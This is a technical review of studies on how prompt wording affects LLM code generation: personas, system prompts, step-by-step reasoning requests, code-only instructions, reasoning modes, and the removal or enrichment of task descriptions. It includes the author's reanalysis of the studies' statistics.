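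Some models come with a default system prompt from their developer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared these defaults with an empty system prompt and with expert personas, using the coding questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.40 with its default and 7.20 with an empty prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.30 with its default and 8.38 with an empty prompt. These differences are well within the reported margins of error. A coding-expert persona lowered Qwen's score to 6.75 and Llama's to 7.15.

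Two models with extra training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored higher with the coding expert persona than with the default. Their average gain across all twelve personas, including ones for creative writing and the humanities, was nearly as large. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added text helped these models more than the expertise did. Nobody ran the code, so the grades may partly reflect how the answers looked. None of these experiments used unit tests to measure the effect of the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant" on its own, so its effect on correctness remains an open question.

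### What is known about personas in general

Doubts about personas started with research on question answering. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions with open models from four families. The personas included occupations such as software engineer and relationships such as mother and friend. None of the personas significantly improved accuracy compared with using no persona, and some lowered it.

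Many prompting guides, including Meta's for its Llama models, recommend a role that fits the topic. Zheng and colleagues found that personas from the question's field beat those from other fields by only about 0.4 percentage points. They also found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best persona for each question, but none of their methods for choosing it came close to that accuracy, and most did little better than a random pick. Much of that possible gain could be due to chance, because when 162 personas answer a multiple-choice question, at least one is likely to get it right by luck.

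The questions covered computer science, but the models only chose answers and did not write programs. Most later work has used similar tasks. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Answers varied more between personas than between these paraphrases, so the choice of role affects the output more than rewording does. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favourable results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details in the persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered performance, even in the largest models.

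Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. The same kind of prompt improved results on some writing and safety tasks, where the benchmark partly measures tone or caution. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) also describes the effects on accuracy as small, uneven and hard to predict, and argues that accuracy alone misses much of what a persona changes. This is consistent with the results for code, where engineer personas changed the length of the answers but not their correctness.

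### Optimised system prompts

*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for general system prompts. It searched for good ones automatically, starting with 9,000 short instructions in nine categories, including roles, emotional appeals and requests for step-by-step reasoning. In each of 25 rounds, a small model predicted how well every candidate prompt would do, and the software discarded the lower half. The software then edited and recombined the best survivors and ran 100 of the resulting prompts on 42 benchmarks. The new scores improved the predictions for the next round.

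On test questions that the search had not used, the average score of three medium-sized open models rose from 0.523 with an empty system prompt to 0.629 with the optimised one, a large gain for a single prompt across so many tasks. The sentence "Let's think step by step" alone raised the score to 0.597, about 70% of that gain. The optimised prompts consist largely of similar advice, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B includes an instruction to break the question into smaller, logical steps. The search selected role descriptions far less often than chance would, although Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Microsoft often use or recommend them.

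The gains also depended on the model. A prompt optimised for one model helped another of similar size much less, and the system prompts did not significantly improve the performance of larger models from the same families. None of the benchmarks involves writing a program, so the study provides no direct evidence about code.

Of the instructions tested on code, Cheng and Mastropaolo's private-reasoning rule is the most similar to these winning prompts. When they added it to the invalid-inputs prompt, without examples and at temperature 0, no model's total changed by more than six of the 230 problems in either language.

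## What happens when the prompt asks for an explanation or reasoning, or drops that request?

One of the four prompts for problem 58 ended with "Explain your approach, then write the function." If a prompt instead asks for the function before the explanation, the explanation cannot affect the function, because each token a model writes depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written.

| Where the text appears | Can it influence the code? | How else it can affect the score |
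|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the code | Yes | It can use up the token limit before the code is complete |
| Comments inside the code | Yes, but only the code that follows them | They make the code longer |
| Explanation after the code | No | It can contain a second piece of code that the harness picks up by mistake |
| Hidden reasoning, which some models produce before the visible answer | Yes | It can use up the token limit or leak into the answer |

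Asking for an explanation could change the code even when the explanation comes after it, because the model reads the request before writing any code. For instance, "Explain your code afterwards" could lead the model to write a simpler function that is easier to explain.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for problems such as those in mathematics and logic. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps allows more computation before the answer and produces intermediate results that the model can use. For problem 58, a line like "find the shared elements, remove duplicates, sort" makes the function less likely to leave out the sorting. However, mistakes in the written steps can also carry over into the code.

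### "Think step by step" in small code models

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, put the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" in front of each problem and compared the results with those for the bare problem. They started with two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They then added larger Qwen models and the base version of CodeLlama-7B. Each model had one attempt per problem, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. These are the HumanEval scores:

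| Model | Bare problem | With the comment | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Qwen 7B, base | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 |
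| DeepSeek 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B, base | 31.1% | 24.4% | −6.7 |

The same comment helped the base version of Qwen 1.5B and harmed the instruction-tuned version. The effects on MBPP and LiveCodeBench went in the same directions but were much smaller. The base model gained 4.0 and 3.4 points, and the instruction-tuned model lost 3.6 and 2.6. Ghoshal and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. With Holm's correction across all 16 comparisons in their main table, only the three gains for Qwen base models and the 15.2-point loss, all on HumanEval, stay significant.

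The harm is no longer detectable in this experiment at 7B and 14B. For the 14B model, the reported p-value is consistent with nine problems gained and five lost, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of almost 7.

The CodeLlama test seems to have covered all 164 problems in the benchmark, although a footnote gives the number as 50. That number can't be right, because with 50 problems every score would be a multiple of 2%. The reported scores, 31.1% and 24.4%, match 51 and 40 correct answers out of 164. The loss of 11 problems therefore deserves more weight than a result from a 50-problem test would. The loss is also evidence against a general rule that base models benefit from the comment.

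### What the token limit explains

The 512-token limit covers everything the model writes, so reasoning before the code leaves less room for the code. With the comment, the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's average answer grew from 227 to 339 tokens. The number of answers that hit the limit without a complete block of code rose from 2 (1.2%) to 15 (9.1%), and all of them failed.

Truncation accounts for only about a third of the loss. Roughly two thirds of the model's complete answers to the bare problems were correct, so 13 more truncated answers should mean about nine fewer correct solutions, or 5 points. The success rate among complete answers also fell, from 66.7% to 52.3%. (These rates imply 108 and 78 solved problems, but the main results imply 106 and 81, so the length analysis probably comes from a separate run.) Ghoshal and colleagues did not test a higher limit, which would have prevented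 some of the loss but probably not most of it.

They suggest that the explanatory text competes with the code, but their results for other comments make this less convincing. On half of HumanEval, the instruction-tuned 1.5B model solved 47.6% of the problems with no added comment, 34.1% with "Think step by step", and 48.8% with "Plan your solution before coding". If writing prose before the code were harmful in itself, asking for a plan should also have lowered the score, unless the model ignored the request. The harm may therefore come from one familiar phrase, which could trigger a style of answer that the model learned in training. Part of it could also be a scoring error, for example if the harness ran a short snippet from the reasoning instead of the final function. Sorting the failed answers by cause would settle this.

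The instruction-tuned DeepSeek model wrote only two more tokens per answer with the comment, so it hardly reasoned at all, and its unchanged score is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help it. In all four small models, simple classifiers could detect the comment from the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) with more than 90% accuracy, starting from the earliest layers. But an extra line of text is easy to detect, and detecting it does not explain why the output changes in one model and stays the same in another.

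### Did reasoning help the base models?

The Qwen base models' scores on the bare problems are suspiciously low. In the experiment with the comment, the 1.5B base model solved 16 bare problems, and 38 with the comment. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which takes HumanEval scores from earlier reports where these exist, lists the same model at 43.9%, or 72 solved problems.

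| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Score listed by Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Bare problem | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 43.9% | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| 7B, base | 61.6% | 17.7% | 34.1% |
| 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 70.7% | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 88.4% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

The instruction-tuned models come within about six points of their listed scores on the bare problems, so the 15.2-point loss is measured from a reasonable baseline. The base models reach less than a third of their listed scores on the bare problems, and only a little over half with the comment. Their gains are therefore mostly a partial recovery from a set-up that suited them badly. This would also explain why the gain grew with model size, since a stronger model has more to recover.

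Overlong answers may have been the problem. On bare problems, 48.2% of the 1.5B base model's answers reached the length limit without a complete code block, possibly because the model, like Codex, kept writing after the function was finished. With the comment, the average answer was shorter and the share of truncated answers fell to 38.4%. The success rate among complete answers also rose, from 19% to 34%, but even 34% is below the listed score for all problems. Faulty code extraction is one possible reason.

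Ghoshal and colleagues tested eleven comments in total on half of HumanEval, and every one raised the 1.5B base model's score above the 4.9% it reached without an added comment. "Think step by step" gave 15.9%, while "Use type hints throughout", which asks for notation rather than reasoning, gave 22.0%. The model apparently benefited from having a line of text in front of the function, whether or not the line mentioned thinking.

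### Larger models and harder problems

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to prompts for six models, from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to GPT-5, on six Python benchmarks. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, they report that the average score fell from 54.10% to 52.03%, and they conclude that the sentence lowers performance across all models.

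However, the paper's table swaps the averages with and without the sentence for the two weakest models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Recalculating from the benchmark scores gives an average across all six models of 53.8% without the sentence and 52.0% with it. The two weakest models gained about one percentage point each, and the other four lost between 0.7 and 5.8 points.

More than half of the overall loss comes from two scores. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use many software libraries, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-Coder-480B both fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. A shared problem with the answer format or the scoring would explain the identical scores at least as well. In a separate test on twelve programming languages, the same sentence raised the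 average by about a point or less. The private-reasoning rule in Cheng and Mastropaolo's system prompts, a similar request, also had little effect without worked examples.

Plans written by another model helped much more. When the prompt included a plan from GPT-5-Mini or reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the average rose to between 57% and 59%. With R1's reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 68.3% to 95.7% on HumanEval. But these gains reflect help from a stronger model, and the plan may already contain most of the solution. GPT-5 gained at most 1.5 points on average.

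Jin and colleagues describe the value of reasoning with a formula from information theory:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the task, C is the reasoning and Y is the correct code. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the code. According to the study, bad reasoning can increase this uncertainty. That can happen in a single case, but the formula averages over all cases, and the average reduction is never negative because an ideal reader would ignore useless reasoning. A real model may follow it anyway, so the formula can't explain why reasoning lowers a score. The study also doesn't measure this quantity, and uses pass rates and token counts as stand-ins.

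Many people think reasoning helps once problems are hard enough, and the best-known support for this in code comes from HumanEval Pro, in which a model solves a HumanEval problem and then uses its own function to solve a harder one. In 2024, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score from 75.0% to 78.0%, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 65.9% to 71.3%. GPT-4o's failures included fewer undefined names, a plausible benefit when one function has to call another. But its net gain was only five problems, which would be significant on the mid-p test only if it still solved every problem it had solved without chain-of-thought prompting. On MBPP Pro, which was built in the same way, none of the four models they tested gained more than 0.3 points.

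Results on MHPP, a set of 210 hard Python problems, are also mixed. In the data from Jin and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" raised the scores of three models and lowered those of the other three. GPT-5 improved from 57.1% to 61.4%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 51.4% to 46.2%. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning prompts with code-only prompts for six models on MHPP and BigCodeBench. They also found no uniform gain, and the effect depended on the model family, the structure of the task and how explicit the prompt was.

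### When the reasoning picks the wrong algorithm

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, show how reasoning can lead a model to fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. In their example, the task is to find the smallest number of products that cost exactly n dollars in total. When the model wrote code directly, it used dynamic programming, which builds the best answer for each amount from the answers for smaller amounts. When it reasoned first, it chose a greedy method, repeatedly subtracting prices from the total, and wrote code to match.

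Greedy methods can miss the best combination. With prices of 1, 3 and 4 dollars and 6 dollars to spend, always taking the most expensive product that fits gives three products (4 + 1 + 1), while 3 + 3 needs only two. The model's plan named the greedy method, and the code followed it. Zhu and colleagues call this overthinking, although the problem here was more one bad decision than too much thought.

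How often this happens is less clear. In the same study, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 48.1% to 40.8% on HumanEval when the prompt included the comment "# Let's think step by step." The comparison may be unfair, because the study's standard setup included two worked examples and the step-by-step prompt had none.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, UnCert-CoT, puts the reasoning inside the code. Before each line, the software checks how uncertain the model is about the next token, for example by measuring how close the probabilities of the two most likely candidates are. If the uncertainty is above a set threshold, the model writes its reasoning in a comment before continuing. This raised the HumanEval score to as much as 56.1%. Part of the gain came from sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the most confident predictions. With only one continuation, the HumanEval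 score was about 53%, roughly five points above the ordinary prompt, and there was no clear gain on MHPP. When the threshold was so low that the model reasoned before almost every line, the method did worse than ordinary generation.

The method assumes that the model is uncertain where it is about to go wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues found that uncertainty early in an answer only weakly predicts whether the finished code will work. It scored about 0.55 to 0.60 on their measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

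### Asking for code only

Many prompts tell the model to return only code. This makes the code easier to extract and saves tokens, but it removes any visible reasoning that might have helped. There is little direct evidence on this trade-off because most experiments compare a request for reasoning with a prompt that gives only the problem, which still leaves the model free to explain itself.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test. Models answered 304 questions about databases in both SQL, a database query language, and Python with pandas, a library for working with tables. The answer format had one field for reasoning and one for code. In the direct condition, the models had to leave the reasoning field empty, which comes close to "no explanation". In four other conditions, they had to fill it with eight labelled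 steps, written as English prose, SQL fragments, Python fragments or pseudocode.

Leelar and colleagues tested six configurations of four models, with three wordings of each question. They also replaced the request for reasoning with three control texts: unrelated filler, a reasoning template with its words in random order, and reasoning about a different question. None of the 252 comparisons with the direct condition was significant after correction. Prompts to "think in SQL" or "think in Python" had no reliable advantage for the language they named.

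This does not rule out modest benefits. GLM-4-32B, for instance, gained 4.6 points in both languages when it reasoned in prose about the original questions, though neither gain was statistically significant after the correction. The harness also let the model repair failed code up to twice, which may have hidden some differences between first attempts.

Averaged over all configurations and both languages, reasoning in prose scored 1.3 points higher than the direct condition on the original questions. Among the control texts, the scrambled template scored 1.4 points higher than the direct condition, the filler 0.9 and the reasoning about a different question 0.8. The scrambled template's advantage was significant in this pooled comparison. Any benefit was small and did not depend on a coherent argument. Similarly, the Qwen base model did better with a comment about type hints than with a request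 to think.

Models sometimes also leave comments and documentation out of the code because of the prompt. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a small program that checks and summarises data files, 40 times with an empty system prompt and 40 times with one that asked for "the minimum code that works" and discouraged docstrings and defensive checks. The second prompt cut the average program from 2,560 to 1,113 tokens, and the share of functions and classes with a docstring from nearly 100% to 38%.

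Across all the prompts in the study, 99.1% of the programs passed the functional test, but the test is very lenient. It runs each program on one five-row file and accepts any non-empty output file, or summary statistics on the screen, without checking whether the numbers are right. Removing documentation did not stop the programs from running, but the test would miss most errors that the missing comments or checks might have caused.

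### Models that already reason

A code-only instruction has a different effect on a model trained to reason before it answers, because the model can still reason before giving an answer that contains only code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) points out that some of these models, such as QwQ and Qwen3, output their reasoning as ordinary text, so researchers can count its tokens. Other models hide their reasoning. Developers often provide a switch or token budget for reasoning, which makes it more a model setting than a matter of prompt wording.

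Turning on a model's reasoning does not always improve its code. In Wang and Zhu (2026), *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Qwen3-32B solved 82.9% of HumanEval with thinking off and only 64.6% with thinking on. Wang and Zhu argue that the model often finds a correct approach early and then spoils it by continuing. As evidence, they report that the score with thinking on rose to 78.2% when they cut the output off early, sampled eight continuations from that point, and stopped there if enough of them agreed.

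That gain of 13.6 points overstates the damage from continued thinking. Choosing among eight continuations helps even with thinking off, where it raised the score by 7.3 points, to 90.2%. The paper's formula for agreement also counts correct continuations, so on code the selection may have used the unit tests. Wang and Zhu did check 29 problems in which the smaller Qwen3-8B reached the right answer and then overwrote it, but these were mathematics problems. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's score in mathematics too, from 91% to 82%. Reasoning usually helps most in mathematics, so something in the set-up, perhaps a token limit, may have lowered the scores with thinking on.

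*IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks, provides a clearer example of output format lowering scores. The models that improved with thinking on gained an average of about 4.7% on sub-problems and 7.65% on complete problems. Others got worse, and *IndustryCode* attributes part of the decline to models that mixed their reasoning into the final code. A parser that separated the two would recover some of these answers without changing the model.

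Leelar and colleagues also compared two models with their internal reasoning on and off. They found significant differences in 16 of 96 comparisons, but in none of the 252 comparisons for visible text. Across all conditions, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 46.6% with reasoning on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 46%. They avoided the common problem of truncated output by giving Gemma a limit of 8,192 tokens with reasoning on and retrying with up to 16,384 when it ran out.

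Early evidence, including their data, doesn't suggest that asking a reasoning model to reason improves its score. In their tests, a request for visible steps in prose changed the two models' average score on the original questions by only 0.1 points with internal reasoning on and 0.4 points with it off. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, lost 0.7 points on average when Jin and colleagues told it to think step by step. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

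## What happens when task instructions are removed, blurred or made fuller?

Asking a model to think step by step doesn't change the task, but editing the task instructions can change which functions are correct, even though the tests stay the same.

Suppose a prompt reads "Write a Python function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists". Deleting the general request for code, "Write a Python function that", leaves the task intact, as long as the model still understands that it should write code. Deleting "sorted" makes the task under-specified, so a lower score may measure how well the model guesses what the tests expect.

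### Deleting only the request

No one seems to have published an experiment that deletes the general request and keeps everything else. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) did the reverse, deleting the descriptions of HumanEval problems but keeping the line "Complete the following Python function" in every prompt. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Döderlein and colleagues in which removing the entire prompt sometimes improved the code, but this removed the description along with the request.

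Indirect evidence suggests that many chat models can do without the instruction line. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, GPT-4o-mini did at least as well when given only the function to complete as it did with an added developer persona. However, o3-mini did much better with any added text.

In MBPP, a single sentence both requests code and describes the task, as in "Write a function to find the similar elements from the given two tuple lists." Deleting "Write a function to" leaves the task description intact, but an experimenter who shortens such sentences further can easily change the task by accident, for example by deleting "similar".

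### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, changed the task on purpose. They had GPT-4 rewrite the HumanEval and MBPP descriptions in three ways. Incomplete versions leave out something essential, ambiguous versions allow several readings, and contradictory versions contain requirements that conflict. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions, and the team corrected the unsuitable ones by hand. Seven models then wrote code for the unchanged tests. These are their average pass@1 scores:

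| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

The strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 86.0% on the original HumanEval descriptions, 61.1% and 56.1% on two other altered versions, and 8.5% on contradictory ones. Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points, but this understates the losses on contradictory HumanEval descriptions, which averaged 61 points and reached 77.5.

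The printed examples show why almost nothing passed. HumanEval's problem 23 is to return the length of a string. The contradictory version changes the return type from a number to text and specifies the length "in string format", so a model that follows it returns "3" where the tests require 3. Problem 28 is to join a list of strings, but the contradictory version specifies an integer as the result. A model can pass these tests only by ignoring part of its instructions. About 95% of GPT-4's programs for contradictory HumanEval descriptions still ran without errors, as we would expect if many of them were working solutions to a different task.

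Incomplete descriptions have a milder form of the same problem. One MBPP task requires a function to check whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position, but the incomplete version mentions only whether they differ. A function that compares the two numbers satisfies the incomplete description but fails the tests, which were written for the original. Some of the altered HumanEval descriptions also omit the function's signature, so even an otherwise correct solution would fail unless the harness supplies the name that the tests call.

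A programmer who received such a description would probably ask a question. Larbi and colleagues tested whether the models could at least recognise unclear descriptions. The best result was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even if a model did ask for clarification, its response would fail under pass@1 because it would contain no function to test.

### Removing one constraint at a time

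Akli and colleagues made smaller changes and compared two kinds of prompt. HumanEval's descriptions are short, while the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems they used come from programming competitions and include a long description, limits on the input, the input and output formats, and several worked examples.

GPT-5-mini produced 3,651 altered prompts of three kinds. The first removes one constraint. The second uses vaguer words, such as "arrange" for "sort", and less informative names for functions and variables. The third adds typing and formatting errors. Another model checked the results, and three researchers checked a sample of 100. The checking model accepted 89% of the constraint removals on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench, so some prompts may have lost more than one requirement, or none.

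Ten models had one attempt at each problem with greedy decoding. The table gives the average change in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Three small models (about 7B) | Five larger models (15B–34B) | GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: constraint removed | −12.6 | −12.1 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval: vaguer wording | −8.9 | −6.0 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
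| HumanEval: typing errors | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench: constraint removed | −0.1 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench: vaguer wording | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: typing errors | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

On HumanEval, stronger models were affected almost as much as weaker ones, which makes sense if the missing information appears nowhere else in the prompt. Vaguer wording lowered scores less than a missing constraint did, and part of that drop may be a scoring error. The tests stayed the same, so the score would fall if the harness couldn't find a renamed function.

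Akli and colleagues attribute the small effects on LiveCodeBench to redundancy, since the examples and format specification often contain the same information as a deleted sentence. The effects may also be small because many LiveCodeBench constraints only limit the size of the input. Deleting "each length is at most a billion" rarely changes which answers are right, whereas HumanEval's few sentences mostly describe what the function does. Comparing the drops in performance by type of constraint would help separate these explanations.

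### Repaired and broken solutions

An average change near zero can hide many changes on individual problems. Akli and colleagues call a solution broken if it passed with the original prompt but failed with the altered one, and repaired if the reverse happened. With vaguer wording, the ratio of repaired to broken solutions was 0.40 on HumanEval and 0.99 on LiveCodeBench, where repairs almost offset breakages. When a constraint was missing, the ratio was 0.20 on HumanEval and 0.89 on LiveCodeBench.

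Each of these figures is an average of ten ratios, one per model, which makes the last one look better than it should. StarCoder2, with 24 repaired solutions and 12 broken, counts as much as GPT-5-mini, with 65 repaired and 105 broken. The combined counts across all ten models are 294 repaired and 387 broken, a ratio of 0.76. For GPT-5-mini alone, McNemar's test gives z = −40/√170 = −3.07; a difference this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. (The table of repairs labels this model GPT-4o-mini, but the counts match GPT-5-mini's scores.) So a missing constraint hurt the model with the highest score on LiveCodeBench, even with the longer prompts.

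The counts also cast doubt on the idea that longer prompts protect working solutions. With vaguer wording, the models lost 16% of their working solutions on HumanEval and 17% on LiveCodeBench. With a missing constraint, they lost 20% and 15%. Scores moved less on LiveCodeBench largely because the models had solved only 24% of its problems to begin with, against 73% on HumanEval, so a similar rate of breakage removed about a third as many points. With vaguer wording, repairs added 4 to 5 points on both benchmarks, which nearly cancelled the loss on LiveCodeBench.

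It is also unclear how many repairs the new wording caused. If an alteration has no systematic effect and solutions flip at random, the ratio will be close to 1. Akli and colleagues respond that the same problems improved in several models. With vaguer wording, 69 LiveCodeBench problems improved in at least two models, but about 58 would have done so by chance if each model's repairs had fallen on random problems. With a missing constraint, 27 did, compared with about 31 expected by chance.

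With vaguer wording, 15 problems improved in three or more models, against about 6 expected by chance. Some of the improvements from vaguer wording therefore probably share a cause, although problems at the edge of several models' abilities would also cluster like this. With missing constraints, 3 problems improved in three or more models, against about 2 expected, which is not clearly more than chance.

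### A deletion that led to correct code

The study's main example is a LiveCodeBench problem about cities connected by roads, with exactly one route between any two cities (programmers call this a tree). The program must find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city.

A trip that returns to its starting point must use every road twice. A trip that can end anywhere saves the way back, and it saves the most if it starts and ends at opposite ends of the longest route in the network. The answer is therefore

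2 × (total length of all roads) − (length of the longest route)

Akli and colleagues deleted one line from a problem about roads between cities, and a model that had failed the problem then wrote a program that passed. The line limited the length of each road to between 1 and 10⁹. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of the longest route, but with the original prompt the model subtracted the longest single road instead. For example, three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city give the same numbers as the problem's sample case. Their total is 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the correct answer is 18 − 7 = 11, while the model got 18 − 4 = 14. After the deletion, the model found the longest route correctly by searching for the city farthest from an arbitrary start and then for the city farthest from that one.

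According to Akli and colleagues, the large number and a note in the sample, "Beware overflow", had led the model to a memorised shortcut. Overflow happens when a number is too big for the space a program reserves for it. Python's integers grow as needed, so deleting the line didn't change which programs were correct, and the code written without it really was better.

The study's explanation is less convincing. A warning about overflow has no obvious connection with choosing the longest road. The study also describes the shortcut as correct for star-shaped networks, but the three roads above form a star, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them. With one attempt per prompt, we can't tell whether the deletion raised the model's chance of success or the result changed by chance.

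Akli and colleagues looked for a cause in all 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a constraint was removed. In 21, the original program had used the right algorithm but misread the input format. In 19, they concluded that the constraint had suggested a wrong algorithm. However, they looked for such causes only where removing a constraint fixed a solution, and it might be just as easy to find plausible reasons why removing one broke a solution.

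### From a bare signature to a full description

Zi and colleagues tested prompts with both less and more detail than the original. Their framework, PartialOrderEval, scores a model on 41 versions of each problem, from no description to a very detailed one. They applied it to HumanEval and to 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming. Half of the ParEval problems require serial code, and half use OpenMP, an interface for spreading work across several processor cores.

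To build the range, GPT-4.1 first wrote the fullest description from the original prompt and the reference solution, explaining the function step by step without copying its code. Zi and colleagues then shortened this text in three ways:

- A language model summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words.
- Software kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its paragraphs, with four versions of each.
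- Software removed a continuous block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its sentences, starting at four different places.

These make 39 versions, and the fullest description and the bare signature bring the total to 41.

With no description, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B still solved 28.0% of HumanEval (46 problems). It solved 79.9% with a 50-word summary, 86.0% with 100 words and 92.1% with 200. With the fullest description it fell to 86.0%, a net loss of ten problems from the 200-word summary and about the same as its 86.6% on the original prompts. Zi and colleagues suggest that too much text may overload the model, but they did not test this.

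On the OpenMP problems, the same model solved 66.7% with the original prompts and 48.3% without any description. It may be able to infer most of what it needs from names like `prefixSum`, which is a standard operation. Its score rose to 80.0% with a 200-word description and 96.7% with the fullest one. On the serial problems, the fullest description raised the score from 80.0% to 98.3%.

The scores near 100% partly follow from how Zi and colleagues built the prompts. They required the fullest descriptions to work for the model being tested, and rewrote or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval descriptions until they did. The descriptions also came from the reference solutions, so they contain parts of the answer as well as the requirements, much like the plans from stronger models in the previous section. The gains show that the model can write parallel code when told how, but they don't show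 that missing requirements in the original prompts account for the full 30 points.

A longer prompt can be less useful than a short summary. The 14B model scored 74.7% on HumanEval when given a random 80% of the paragraphs, lower than with the 50-word summary. Random deletion can remove the only paragraph that specifies what the function returns, while a summary keeps the main points.

To find out which details help, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of each summary. Almost every summary stated the goal, even the shortest. Longer ones more often specified the inputs, outputs, core behaviour, edge cases and implementation steps. Scores also rose with length, so these details may have helped, but anything else that summarisers tend to leave out of short texts would show the same pattern. Zi and colleagues recommend ablations that test each type of detail separately.

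### Rewriting prompts that always failed

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, started instead from tasks that models had failed. Each of four models made ten attempts at every task in HumanEval+, BigCodeBench and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. In 2,369 cases, a model failed all ten attempts at a task. The researchers then gave the model the error messages from the tests and up to five rounds to correct its code, and it succeeded in 986 of these cases.

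Next, the model rewrote the original prompt with the errors and the correct code in front of it. Midolo and colleagues ran each rewritten prompt ten times and counted it as a success if at least one run passed. This produced 690 successful prompts, and they derived ten guidelines from 627 of them. The five most common types of addition were:

| Type of addition | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
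| Details of the algorithm | 57% | The formula that defines the Jacobsthal numbers, a sequence in mathematics |
| Input and output format | 44% | The exact labels for the axes of a plot |
| More examples | 24% | What the function returns for empty lists |
| Conditions on the result | 23% | Negative numbers in binary start with a minus sign |
| Required libraries | 19% | What each library is for |

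The other five were exact error handling (12%), firmer language such as "must" (9%), conditions on the input (7%), consistent variable names (3%) and spelling out both sides of a condition instead of writing "otherwise" (1%).

Luck on an eleventh attempt explains very little here, because the procedure began by running each task's original prompt once more, and none of those runs passed.

A bigger problem is that the study includes only tasks that always failed, so it can't show how often the same additions would break a prompt that already works. The models also had information about what the tests checked when they rewrote the prompts. Midolo and colleagues excluded rewritten prompts that contained the code, or that contained details that could only have come from the tests. Yet one of their examples adds the axis label "Frequency [Hz]", which a developer could hardly have guessed from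 the original description. For tasks like this, the new prompt may help only because it reveals a hidden requirement.

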